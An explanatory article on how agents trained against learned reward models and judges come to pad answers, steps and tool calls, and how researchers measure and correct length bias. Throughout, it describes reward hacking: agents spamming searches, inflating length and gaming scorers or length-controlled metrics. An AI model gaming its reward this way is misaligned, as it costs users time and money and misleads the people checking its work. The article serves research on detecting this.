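# Verbosity and step-count gaming in agents scored by learned reward models

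## How a learned score comes to reward doing more

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns and calls outside programs, such as a search engine or a code runner. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the scorer is a simple program that checks the answer, but often it is another trained model, whose number is only an estimate of quality. An agent can raise that estimate by writing more, taking more steps or making more tool calls, without getting more done. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. Users spend more money and wait longer, and anyone who has to check the agent's work has more to read.

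### The agent loop

*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes the usual agent loop. At each turn, or step, the model writes some reasoning and then either calls a tool or returns the final answer, which ends the run. The result of a tool call is added to the text the model works from at the next step. The full record of a run, with its reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and answer, is a trajectory. The model being trained is the policy, a rule for choosing the next output given everything so far.

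The model being trained does not write the tool outputs. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that trainers leave those tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) out of the training calculation so that the model does not learn to imitate a search engine. The model still learns when to call the search engine and how many times.

Suppose a user asks for the population of the town where the director of a certain film was born. The agent has to look up the director, then the birthplace, then the population, and each lookup depends on the one before. A short run makes those three tool calls and answers correctly. A padded run gives the same correct answer after nine calls. Besides the three it needs, it repeats the first search twice, reopens two pages it has already read, and looks up two of the director's other films.

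The six extra calls are padding, meaning text, steps or tool calls that one could remove without making the result worse or less well supported. A call that confirmed the population figure in a second source would not be padding, even though the answer would stay the same, because the user would have more reason to believe it.

### The plain check

A program that compares the final answer with a reference answer gives both runs a 1. This is an outcome reward, a single reward for the final result, such as whether the answer is right or the tests pass. *TRACE* (2026) describes the standard set-up as giving this reward only once the run is complete. The reward does not depend on the steps taken, so by itself it gives the padded run no advantage.

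Scoring an agent by matching its final answer to a reference has drawbacks. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models can judge individual steps by tool-using agents, describes the signal as coarse and sparse, since one number has to represent a long chain of decisions. The larger problem is that many tasks, such as writing a market report or planning a holiday, have no reference answer to match, so developers use a learned scorer for them.

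### From preferences to a score

The classic learned scorer starts from preference pairs. Annotators, who may be people or other models, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to give each response a number $r$, such that the numbers account for the picks. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula, which puts the probability that response A beats response B at

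$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice, which pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the resulting scores as absolute measurements.

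Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe a more troubling consequence in *Reward Bias Substitution*: many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and collecting more comparisons does not settle which is right. A feature that only correlates with quality can therefore be impossible to tell apart from quality in the data.

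Length is such a feature. If the longer response wins 60% of the comparisons in a dataset, a crude reward model whose only input is which response is longer fits best by giving the longer one a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The bonus is correct on average for that dataset, but it is the same whether a response is longer because it contains more or because it repeats itself. A real reward model has the whole text as input, so it can reward the content directly and rely less on length, though how much less has to be measured.

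### Four learned scorers

The procedure above directly produces a response-level reward model. In the common design that Lambert describes, a small extra layer on a language model turns its internal state at the last token into one number for the entire response. When the response comes from an agent, the reward model can score the final answer alone or the whole trajectory as one long text. The choice matters because the padding in the example does not appear in the final answer.

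A process reward model scores each step. In mathematical reasoning, a step is a segment of the written solution; for an agent, *TRACE* treats the tool call as the natural boundary between steps. Lambert notes that the training labels are typically −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and +1 for a correct one, and that they reflect the step's correctness, not necessarily its progress toward a solution. A repeated search is not an error, so this labelling scheme doesn't require a lower score for it. Whether extra harmless steps raise the total depends on how the developer combines the step scores.

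A judge is a general language model instructed to score or compare outputs, used in place of a trained reward model. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) concerns judges that read a whole trajectory and predict whether the agent succeeded, without access to the true outcome. It mainly addresses over-crediting, in which a judge can pass a failed run that the agent describes fluently. This problem has more to do with narration than length, though a longer run has more room for narration.

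A rubric grader scores an output against written criteria and adds up the points. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) used one as the training reward for tool-using agents, with a score from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The criteria covered task fulfilment, choice of tools, grounding in the tool outputs and accuracy of the parameters. A model wrote them from the task description and the list of tools before any runs, partly so that long and noisy trajectories could not influence them. The grader still reads the trajectory when it applies the criteria, so length and noise could still affect the score.

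The vocabulary in this field is loose. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) uses "outcome reward" for any score of a complete response, including one from a Bradley-Terry model, and an "outcome reward model" is a learned predictor of whether an answer will turn out correct. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether a score came from a plain check or from a learned model.

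### What training does with the score

Much current work on agents uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several trajectories for the same task and compares them with one another. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the core of it. Each trajectory has an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes the actions in a trajectory more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every action in a trajectory shares the same advantage, and a group with identical rewards yields no signal at all.

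If the short run and the padded run form a group of two, the plain check gives both a reward of 1, so both advantages are zero and training favors neither run. If a learned scorer instead gives the short run 2.0 and the padded run 2.1, the mean is 2.05, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are −1 and +1. Training then makes all nine tool calls in the padded run more likely, including the six useless ones, and makes the short run's three calls less likely in that context. A bias of only 0.001 toward the padded run would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any difference between the two scores to the same size.

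Failed runs in the group weaken this effect. If the group also includes two wrong runs that score 0, the short and padded runs get advantages of about 0.95 and 1.05, so training rewards both and favors the padded run only slightly. A small bias therefore has most of its effect on tasks the policy has already mastered, where runs differ in little else.

Trainers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues apply the standard formula for the end point of this training to single responses. If we treat a whole run as a single response, the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of the padded run against the short one by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in their scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means the padded run wins only 52.5% of comparisons. With β at 0.02, the value in one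 of the Lamparth experiments, that gap multiplies the odds by about 150. Real training stops well short of that limit, but it still turns a faint preference into a strong habit.

Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. Here the policy gets better at earning the score on new tasks as well as old ones, but a higher score no longer reliably means it is meeting the goal better.

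### Why length gets in

The bias towards length begins with human raters. Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or more trustworthy to someone evaluating them quickly. A reward model trained on many raters learns their average preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, makes the same observation and adds that a labeller may also reward confidence when the answer is wrong. Shen, Zheng and colleagues had already described length as a confounder that reward models learn as a shortcut in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), and reported a strong correlation between length and score.

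Raw preference data can favor longer responses only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined human preference data in which chosen responses averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%.

The policy controls length directly, so it can always make an answer longer, even when making it more accurate is hard or beyond its ability. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a learned reward doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. Quality improved as well, but most of the extra length was unnecessary, because a modified version of the training raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, matching or beating the ordinary version, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

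Those were single answers in a chat setting. For agents, tokens, steps, tool calls and citations are all length-like proxies, countable amounts of output or activity that a scorer may reward as if they were quality. An over-active agent is not proof that this has happened, because over-activity can also arise without a learned scorer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes two runs of a search agent trained with programmed rewards. In one, the reward measured only the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference, and the agent still spammed searches and became "busy, not better". In the other, the reward added points for good search behaviour to points for a correct answer. By step 1,000 that reward had climbed to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from roughly 27% to 20%. The agent was hacking its reward,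 but it was making only about one query per question.

### Why length cannot simply be ruled out

Developers can't simply subtract length's contribution from the score, because length is related to quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction for length but acknowledges, among its limitations, that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero. People tend to rate an explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, and sometimes they explicitly ask for more detail.

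Lamparth and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts a feature as spurious if expected true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the response's other features are known. Length is not always spurious by this test, because it stands in for things that nobody has measured separately, such as coverage or evidence. Length bias is therefore more usefully defined as a scorer's tendency to give longer responses higher or lower scores when quality is held fixed, rather than as any correlation between length and score.

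The same tension appears in the instructions people write for judges. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation. It includes an instruction to consider the depth and level of detail of each response and, a few lines later, an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. Both are sensible, but to follow them together the judge must distinguish detail from mere length, and it is doubtful whether it can.

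The problem is harder with agents, because an agent that does too little often fails the task. If the film example had a third run that stopped after two tool calls and guessed the population wrongly, a good scorer should rank the three-call run first, the nine-call run second and the two-call run last. Neither always preferring more calls nor always preferring fewer would produce that order. A fixed target of three calls wouldn't help for long either, because the next question may need nine.

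## Measuring length bias in preference data and reward models

A developer can test whether a reward model for single answers favors length by counting how often the longer answer wins in the training data, correlating the model's scores with length, and rescoring answers after changing their length but not their content. The first two methods are easier because they use existing data, but neither distinguishes a bias from a proper preference for answers that are longer because they contain more. Editing answers takes more work but comes closer to holding quality fixed.

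*BiasReducer* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing biases in reward models, distinguishes length bias from verbosity bias, a preference for unnecessarily detailed or repetitive responses. A reward model can have length bias without verbosity bias if, for example, it penalizes every long answer, including those that need to be long.

### Counting wins for the longer answer

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer answer was preferred in three datasets. WebGPT holds about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums and uses upvotes as the preference. RLCD pairs synthetic dialogue replies, and the losing reply may come, for instance, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. The longer answer won 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

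These majorities are modest, but the reward models trained on the data picked the preferred answer only 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer therefore achieves roughly half of the reward models' improvement over random guessing.

That comparison doesn't show whether the reward model uses the rule. To check, the developer can measure accuracy only on pairs whose two answers are about the same length, since length can't decide them. Suppose a reward model is right on 65% of all pairs. If it is right on only 52% of the matched pairs, it has probably learned little besides length. If it stays near 65%, it must be using something else. But matched pairs may be harder for other reasons or come from different kinds of prompt, so length may not explain all of a drop. There may also be too few matched pairs to give a stable figure.

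The same count can be applied to a reward model's own choices. *PIKA* (2025), which built synthetic training data, had a reward model choose among five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The model chose the longest answer in 30.8% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance, and its choices were on average 7.5% longer than the answers it rejected. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That seems right, but a scorer that picks the longest answer about 1.5 times as often as chance would still push a policy toward longer answers in training.

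Judging whether the longer answer deserved to win requires a measure of quality separate from these counts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases in pairs and also scored them on safety-critical criteria. The winning answers were systematically longer, but preference was associated with worse scores on those criteria. Length was clearly not a proxy for safety there, although it may have been a proxy for something else the raters valued, such as thoroughness.

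### Correlating reward with length

The next step is to score many answers and correlate the scores with length. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed this correlation within each set, and averaged the results. The averages were 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

WebGPT's preference data favored longer answers the least, yet its reward model's scores had the highest correlation with length. The share of pairs won by the longer answer is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a reward model will depend on length. To see why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each training pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means the model learned little from them. When the model ranked a pair confidently, it usually scored the longer answer higher, whether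 the ranking was right or wrong. A fairly small set of easy examples in which the longer answer won may therefore dominate what a reward model learns.

The team also discarded pairs until longer answers won as often as they lost at each size of length gap. In reward models trained on the balanced data, the correlation between reward and length was −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but still 0.62 on RLCD. Imbalance in the data evidently explained most of the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but little of it on RLCD.

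#### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

Singhal and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt. Many evaluations instead pool all answers to all prompts and compute one correlation, which can differ from the within-prompt correlation in size and even in sign.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two prompts. For a prompt requesting a definition, a 50-word answer gets 1.0 and a 100-word answer gets 0.8. For a prompt requesting an essay, a 500-word answer gets 3.0 and a 550-word answer gets 2.8. The correlation between length and score is +0.98 over all four answers, but −1 within each prompt because the shorter answer scores higher.

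The reason is that the pooled covariance is a sum of two parts. With $L$ for length, $r$ for reward and $x$ for the prompt,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(L, r \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid x],\ \mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big)$$

The first term is the average covariance among answers to the same prompt. The second measures whether prompts that draw long answers also have high average scores. In the example, the second term is large and positive, so it outweighs the first.

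Only the first term matters for training. A reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. This changes the pooled correlation but, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, not the policy that results from training. Both GRPO and best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, compare answers within a single prompt.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured both kinds of correlation on the same answers. They used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. One was an older model built on the DeBERTa language model, and the other four were newer ones from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI. The average absolute correlation across the five models was 0.316 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts. Most of the apparent dependence on length therefore came from differences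 between prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues then applied a length correction that Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, had fitted to pooled scores. The pooled correlation fell to 0.037, but within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, to 0.12, and all four newer models ended up scoring longer answers lower. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would have missed this. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed on a fixed set of answers can certify that a correction will work in training.

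Pooling can also hide a strong association between length and score. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), judges scored 1,200 responses by Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The pooled correlation between score and length was +0.178. Within individual prompt categories, it reached +0.548 where the user claimed authority and fell to −0.163 where the user wanted praise, because the most flattering replies to those prompts were short and effusive. These categories are broader than single prompts, but pooling across them can mislead in a similar way.

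#### What a correlation leaves open

A within-prompt correlation is the better measure, but it still does not separate length bias from real value. In the Gemini case, either the judges scored longer responses higher because of their length, or longer responses really contained more flattery. *The Granularity Gap* does not determine which explanation is right, though it notes that a judge biased by length alone should have produced a positive correlation in every category.

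Huang and colleagues state the assumption that would let one read the relation between reward and length as pure bias. Take any two lengths $c_1$ and $c_2$, and let $\Delta^*$ be the true difference in quality between a response of the first length and one of the second. The assumption is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^* \mid c_1, c_2\big] = 0$$

If answers of different lengths are equally good on average, any systematic difference between their average rewards is bias. This assumption fails whenever short answers tend to leave out something the user needed, and a correction based on it would then remove part of the quality signal.

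A standard correlation coefficient measures a straight-line relation, so it can be near zero for a reward that rises with length up to a point and then falls. An average correlation near zero can also result from positive correlations on some prompts and negative ones on others. Before concluding that a reward model is neutral, it helps to plot score against length and check how much the correlation varies across prompts.

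### Editing the answer

An experiment avoids much of this trouble because the developer sets the length. In the basic version, the developer lengthens an answer without adding anything useful and checks whether the score changes. For an agent, the developer would add unnecessary steps or tool calls to a run.

Fein and colleagues measured length bias in learned reward models using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they sampled many solutions from a small Llama model, used a program to check the answers, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be more verbose, averaging 477 words.

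The team then measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise correct solution and then with the verbose one. A reward model without length bias should do equally well both times. It can still score the verbose solution slightly lower, since a reader may reasonably prefer the concise one, but the deduction for padding shouldn't be large enough to put the verbose solution below the incorrect one.

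All five reward models showed a statistically significant gap, but not all in the same direction. The older DeBERTa model picked the correct solution at chance when it was concise and at a high rate when it was verbose. Several newer models became more likely to prefer the wrong solution when the correct one was lengthened. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can produce a bias against verbose answers.

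The edit test can also disagree with the correlations. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models with this reversed bias, had a pooled correlation of +0.27 between score and length on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. Its within-prompt correlation was +0.13 on the AlpacaEval prompts and +0.02 on GSM8K. From those figures alone, a developer would have guessed that length raised its scores slightly or had no effect. One possible explanation is that the edits nearly tripled the solution's length, well beyond the range of natural answers. Another is that naturally longer answers are slightly better, which offsets the model's penalty for padding.

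A model that rewrites an answer to change its length may also change its tone or structure, or introduce an error. The developer should therefore check the rewritten answers and include a control, such as a paraphrase of unchanged length, to measure how much rewriting alone changes the score. The method is easiest to use when correctness can be checked. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure directly in open-ended writing, where judging whether extra words add content is subjective.

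Developers can also measure length bias with response pairs from existing benchmarks. In 2026, *BiasReducer* tested reward models on the hard portion of RM-Bench, where style and quality conflict, and on JudgeBiasBench, which has a separate subset for length. A model that scores well overall but poorly on such pairs is probably relying on style.

### What the 2023 training experiments found

To find out how much length bias matters during training, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B models with PPO, then a common reinforcement learning algorithm, against learned reward models for their three datasets. Both reward and response length increased in every case.

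To split the gain, they sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average reward within each bucket. The gain that remains at equal length is

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{before}}\big)$$

where NRG stands for non-length reward gain and $w_b$ is the share of all answers that fall in bucket $b$. Dividing it by the total gain gives the fraction that a shift toward longer answers does not explain.

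They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that looked at nothing but length,

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

with a target length $L$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. To compare the results they used simulated annotators, which are language-model judges that choose between two answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
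| Average tokens after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average tokens after training on length only | 118 | 252 | 98 |

On WebGPT, length accounted for 98% of the gain in reward. That figure is uncertain because answers before and after training overlapped little in length, so few length buckets allowed a comparison. When the team held the policy closer to its starting point, which produced more overlap, length still explained about 85% of the gain. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow.

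The length-only results are more surprising, because a reward that ignored content did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators might favor long answers, but that would not fully explain the result. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Training on length must therefore have changed something else as well. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out rambling, so the policy lengthened its answers by being more descriptive. Without that penalty, the win rates from length-only training fell to 53% and 51%.

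Training on learned rewards can still lengthen answers, as ordinary GRPO did in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, but the paper's modified training shows that better answers need not be much longer. Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models and found far weaker within-prompt correlations with length than the 0.55 to 0.72 found in 2023, although the prompts and answers were different. Several of the newer models penalised verbosity, so a developer in 2026 has to measure the direction of a reward model's length bias as well as its size.

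### Taking length out of a win rate

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. If the judge or the voters favor longer answers, a model can raise its win rate by writing more. Comparing only answers of equal length would remove this bias but discard most of the data. A regression uses all the comparisons to estimate how much length contributes to the win rate, then removes that contribution.

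#### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval sends 805 instructions to a model and to a fixed baseline, and a language-model judge, which was GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version, picks the better answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model the judge's choice between model $m$ and baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}_m - \mathrm{len}_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

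Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. The $\theta$ terms are the general quality of the two models, and $\phi$ is the effect of length. The scale $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function flattens out so that a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length-controlled win rate is what remains when the lengths are equal and the length term is zero, averaged over the instructions:

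$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Without the tanh and the instruction term, a quality term of 0.2, a length coefficient of 0.6 and a standardised length difference of 1 give a raw win rate of $\sigma(0.2 + 0.6)$, or 69%. Setting the length term to zero gives a length-controlled rate of $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, so most of the model's lead came from length. The tanh in the full formula would reduce the length term to about 0.46 and the raw rate to 66%, but would leave the controlled rate at 55%.

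Length control made AlpacaEval much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. With length control, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Three models tuned with PairRM, an open reward model, each fell eight places on the leaderboard. AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models in common, the improvement was not quite statistically significant.

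Length control can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The losses then coincided with short length, so the regression attributed them to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

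Researchers still use the measure in 2026. Fein and colleagues, for instance, used it to judge answers that corrected reward models had picked by best-of-N. They note that its main limit for this purpose is that the adjustment is based on the whole set of examples and may be wrong for a particular prompt. A reward model can therefore favor length on some prompts, penalize it on others, and still have a good length-controlled win rate.

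#### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes between two anonymous answers, so the bias at issue belongs to the voters. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the regression behind the ranking:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big)$$

Each $\beta$ is a model's strength, each $z_s$ is a difference in style between the two answers, and each $\gamma_s$ is the effect of that difference on votes. The style features were length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the feature before any rescaling is

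$$z_{\text{len}} = \frac{\mathrm{len}_A - \mathrm{len}_B}{\mathrm{len}_A + \mathrm{len}_B}$$

A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The ranking uses only the $\beta$ values. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

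The Arena regression estimates one length effect for all models, while AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each. A shared effect makes it harder for a single model's losses from bad answers to be attributed to short length. But it assumes that extra length wins the same number of votes for every model, which is doubtful if some models use the space for evidence and others for repetition.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji counts and emotional tone to the features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard launched in 2025, uses the same approach to control for length, formatting and loading time. In 2026, *BiasReducer* used Arena votes to select comparisons where the human preference conflicts with style, and tested reward models on them.

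#### What the regressions cannot separate

Both regressions remove the whole effect of length. But Li and colleagues note that on a reasoning question, writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better. Suppose that in the worked example, half of the length coefficient reflects useful content and half is bias. A fair comparison would then keep half of the length term, or 0.3, and the model would deserve a win rate of $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. The controlled figure of 55% would be about seven points too low, and the raw figure of 69% about seven points too high. The votes and lengths alone are not enough to separate useful content from bias.

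Length also correlates with features other than quality. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to have behaved badly. For the same model and prompt, replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than replies that did not. A judge that penalised this flattery and ignored length would still appear to favour longer answers in a regression on length alone. Adding flattery to the regression would help, but researchers can only adjust for features they have thought to measure. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials for this reason, since a length set by the experimenter does not depend on what else the answer contains.

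## Testing whether a judge of agent runs favours extra steps

Checking whether longer agent runs score higher is a poor way to test whether a judge rewards padding. It works even less well than it does for single answers, because an agent in trouble usually keeps going. It searches again, retries a broken command or drifts off task, and often stops only when it runs out of steps. Long runs therefore tend to be bad, and a good judge will score them low for that reason alone.

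### Long runs are often failing runs

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) contains about 1,300 runs by web agents, which experts labelled for success, unintended side effects and unnecessary repetition. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) split these runs by whether the agent had exceeded its step budget. The experts had labelled 663 of the 707 runs that exceeded the budget (94%) as failures. Of the 595 runs that the agent ended itself, they had labelled 52.4% as successes.

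Part of this gap arises because an agent that hits the budget may never reach its answer. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 runs that had ended within budget and been labelled successful, and considered 8 of them failures. Even if that proportion held throughout, about 38% of the runs within budget would still be successes, compared with at most 6% of the others. Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three of them on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. Failed runs took about 20 more steps than successful ones for two of the agents and 49 more for the third.

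Suppose a judge gives every success a 1 and every failure a 0, then adds 0.2 to each over-budget run for its length. On the AgentRewardBench runs, the over-budget runs would average 0.26 and the others 0.52, so the judge would appear biased against length even though it rewards it. The over-budget runs would have the higher average only if the bonus exceeded 0.46.

Comparing only runs with the same outcome helps, as does choosing runs so that length no longer predicts the outcome. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests judges that can inspect the agent's environment themselves, takes the second approach for its desktop tasks. It includes successes that took many steps and failures that ended early, so that a judge can't do well by treating length as a sign of failure. But a long success may come from a harder task or a more careful agent, so the selected runs still differ in much besides length.

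### The step-padding test

One way to test for this bias is to insert steps that add nothing into a good run and see whether the judge prefers the original or the longer version. The task, the useful steps and the final answer stay the same, so any preference for the longer version must come from the added steps.

In the earlier film example, the developer would add the six useless calls and their outputs to the three-call run. If the judge scores one run at a time, the developer compares the scores of the original and padded runs. If it compares runs in pairs, the developer shows it the pair in both orders, because many judges favour whichever option comes first.

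KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, includes a version of this test in an open-source toolkit for auditing judges. It appends repeated steps to a reference run, and KC defines the judge's trajectory-length bias as

$$v = \frac{\text{judgments that prefer the padded run}}{\text{all judgments on padded pairs}}$$

The reference run is better by construction, so nobody has to label the pairs, and a reliable judge should have a rate near zero.

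KC reports no measured rate for agent runs. *BabelJudge* gives padding rates only for text answers with repeated sentences, all from one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. It preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of judgments in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. For each language, KC padded ten answers to two degrees and showed them in both orders. That makes 40 judgments per language, of which the judge preferred the padded answer in 3 for English and 10 for Hindi. These numbers are too small to compare languages with confidence. They are also weak evidence about agents, since a repeated tool call can pass for diligence more easily than a repeated sentence can.

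A developer using the toolkit should check the rate $v$ at which the judge prefers the padded version, as well as KC's overall reliability score. That score includes a factor of $1 - 0.7\max(0,\,2v-1)$, which deducts nothing unless $v$ exceeds one half. A judge that prefers the padded version in 40% of cases would lose no points, but a policy in training could still learn which kinds of padding work on that judge.

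A judge that always picks the shorter run would pass the step-padding test, so the developer also needs pairs in which the shorter run is worse. *BabelJudge* can make such pairs by removing a middle step or cutting a run off halfway. In the film example, the run that stops after two calls and guesses would also work.

The kind of padding also matters. An exact copy of an earlier call is easy to recognise as useless, but a search for the director's other films is harder because it returns new, irrelevant information. A developer can insert one kind at a time to find out which kinds the judge rewards. A call that confirms the answer in a second source isn't padding, so it doesn't belong in the test.

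*BabelJudge* can show the judge only the sequence of tool calls or the full record, including the agent's reasoning. If a judge prefers the padded run only when shown the full record, it is probably responding to the agent's narration rather than the number of calls.

A judge that fails the test by preferring a padded run may have detected the extra steps and given them no weight, or even counted them as effort. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) asked several judges directly whether the agent was looping in each of 292 AgentRewardBench runs. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of real loops they caught with the share of their alarms that were correct, were between 84% and 90%. Judges can evidently detect at least the more obvious repetition when asked about it.

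### Plan-RewardBench and effort bias

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct report that judges reward needless tool calls. It introduces Plan-RewardBench, which has 1,171 pairs of runs by tool-using agents. Both runs in a pair have the same task and tools, and the scorer has to pick the better run. The pairs cover unsafe requests that the agent should refuse, tasks for which the tools are irrelevant or missing, complex planning, and recovery from errors. The paper tests only learned scorers, which are either reward models or language models acting as judges.

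To build the pairs, the team had several models attempt each task. About 70% of the runs in the benchmark are natural attempts, and the rest contain deliberate flaws, such as an unnecessary tool call or a blind retry. A panel of judges scored each run from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and the team took the median. They then paired a high-scoring run with a lower-scoring one and kept the pair only if a separate comparison confirmed the order.

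The labels therefore come mainly from language models, which could share the biases that the benchmark is meant to expose. The rubric gives some protection, since it assigns a 3 to a run that calls a tool when a direct answer would do. Wang and colleagues also had two people choose the better run in 291 of the pairs. The two agreed well with each other, but the paper's agreement statistic does not measure whether they agreed with the panel.

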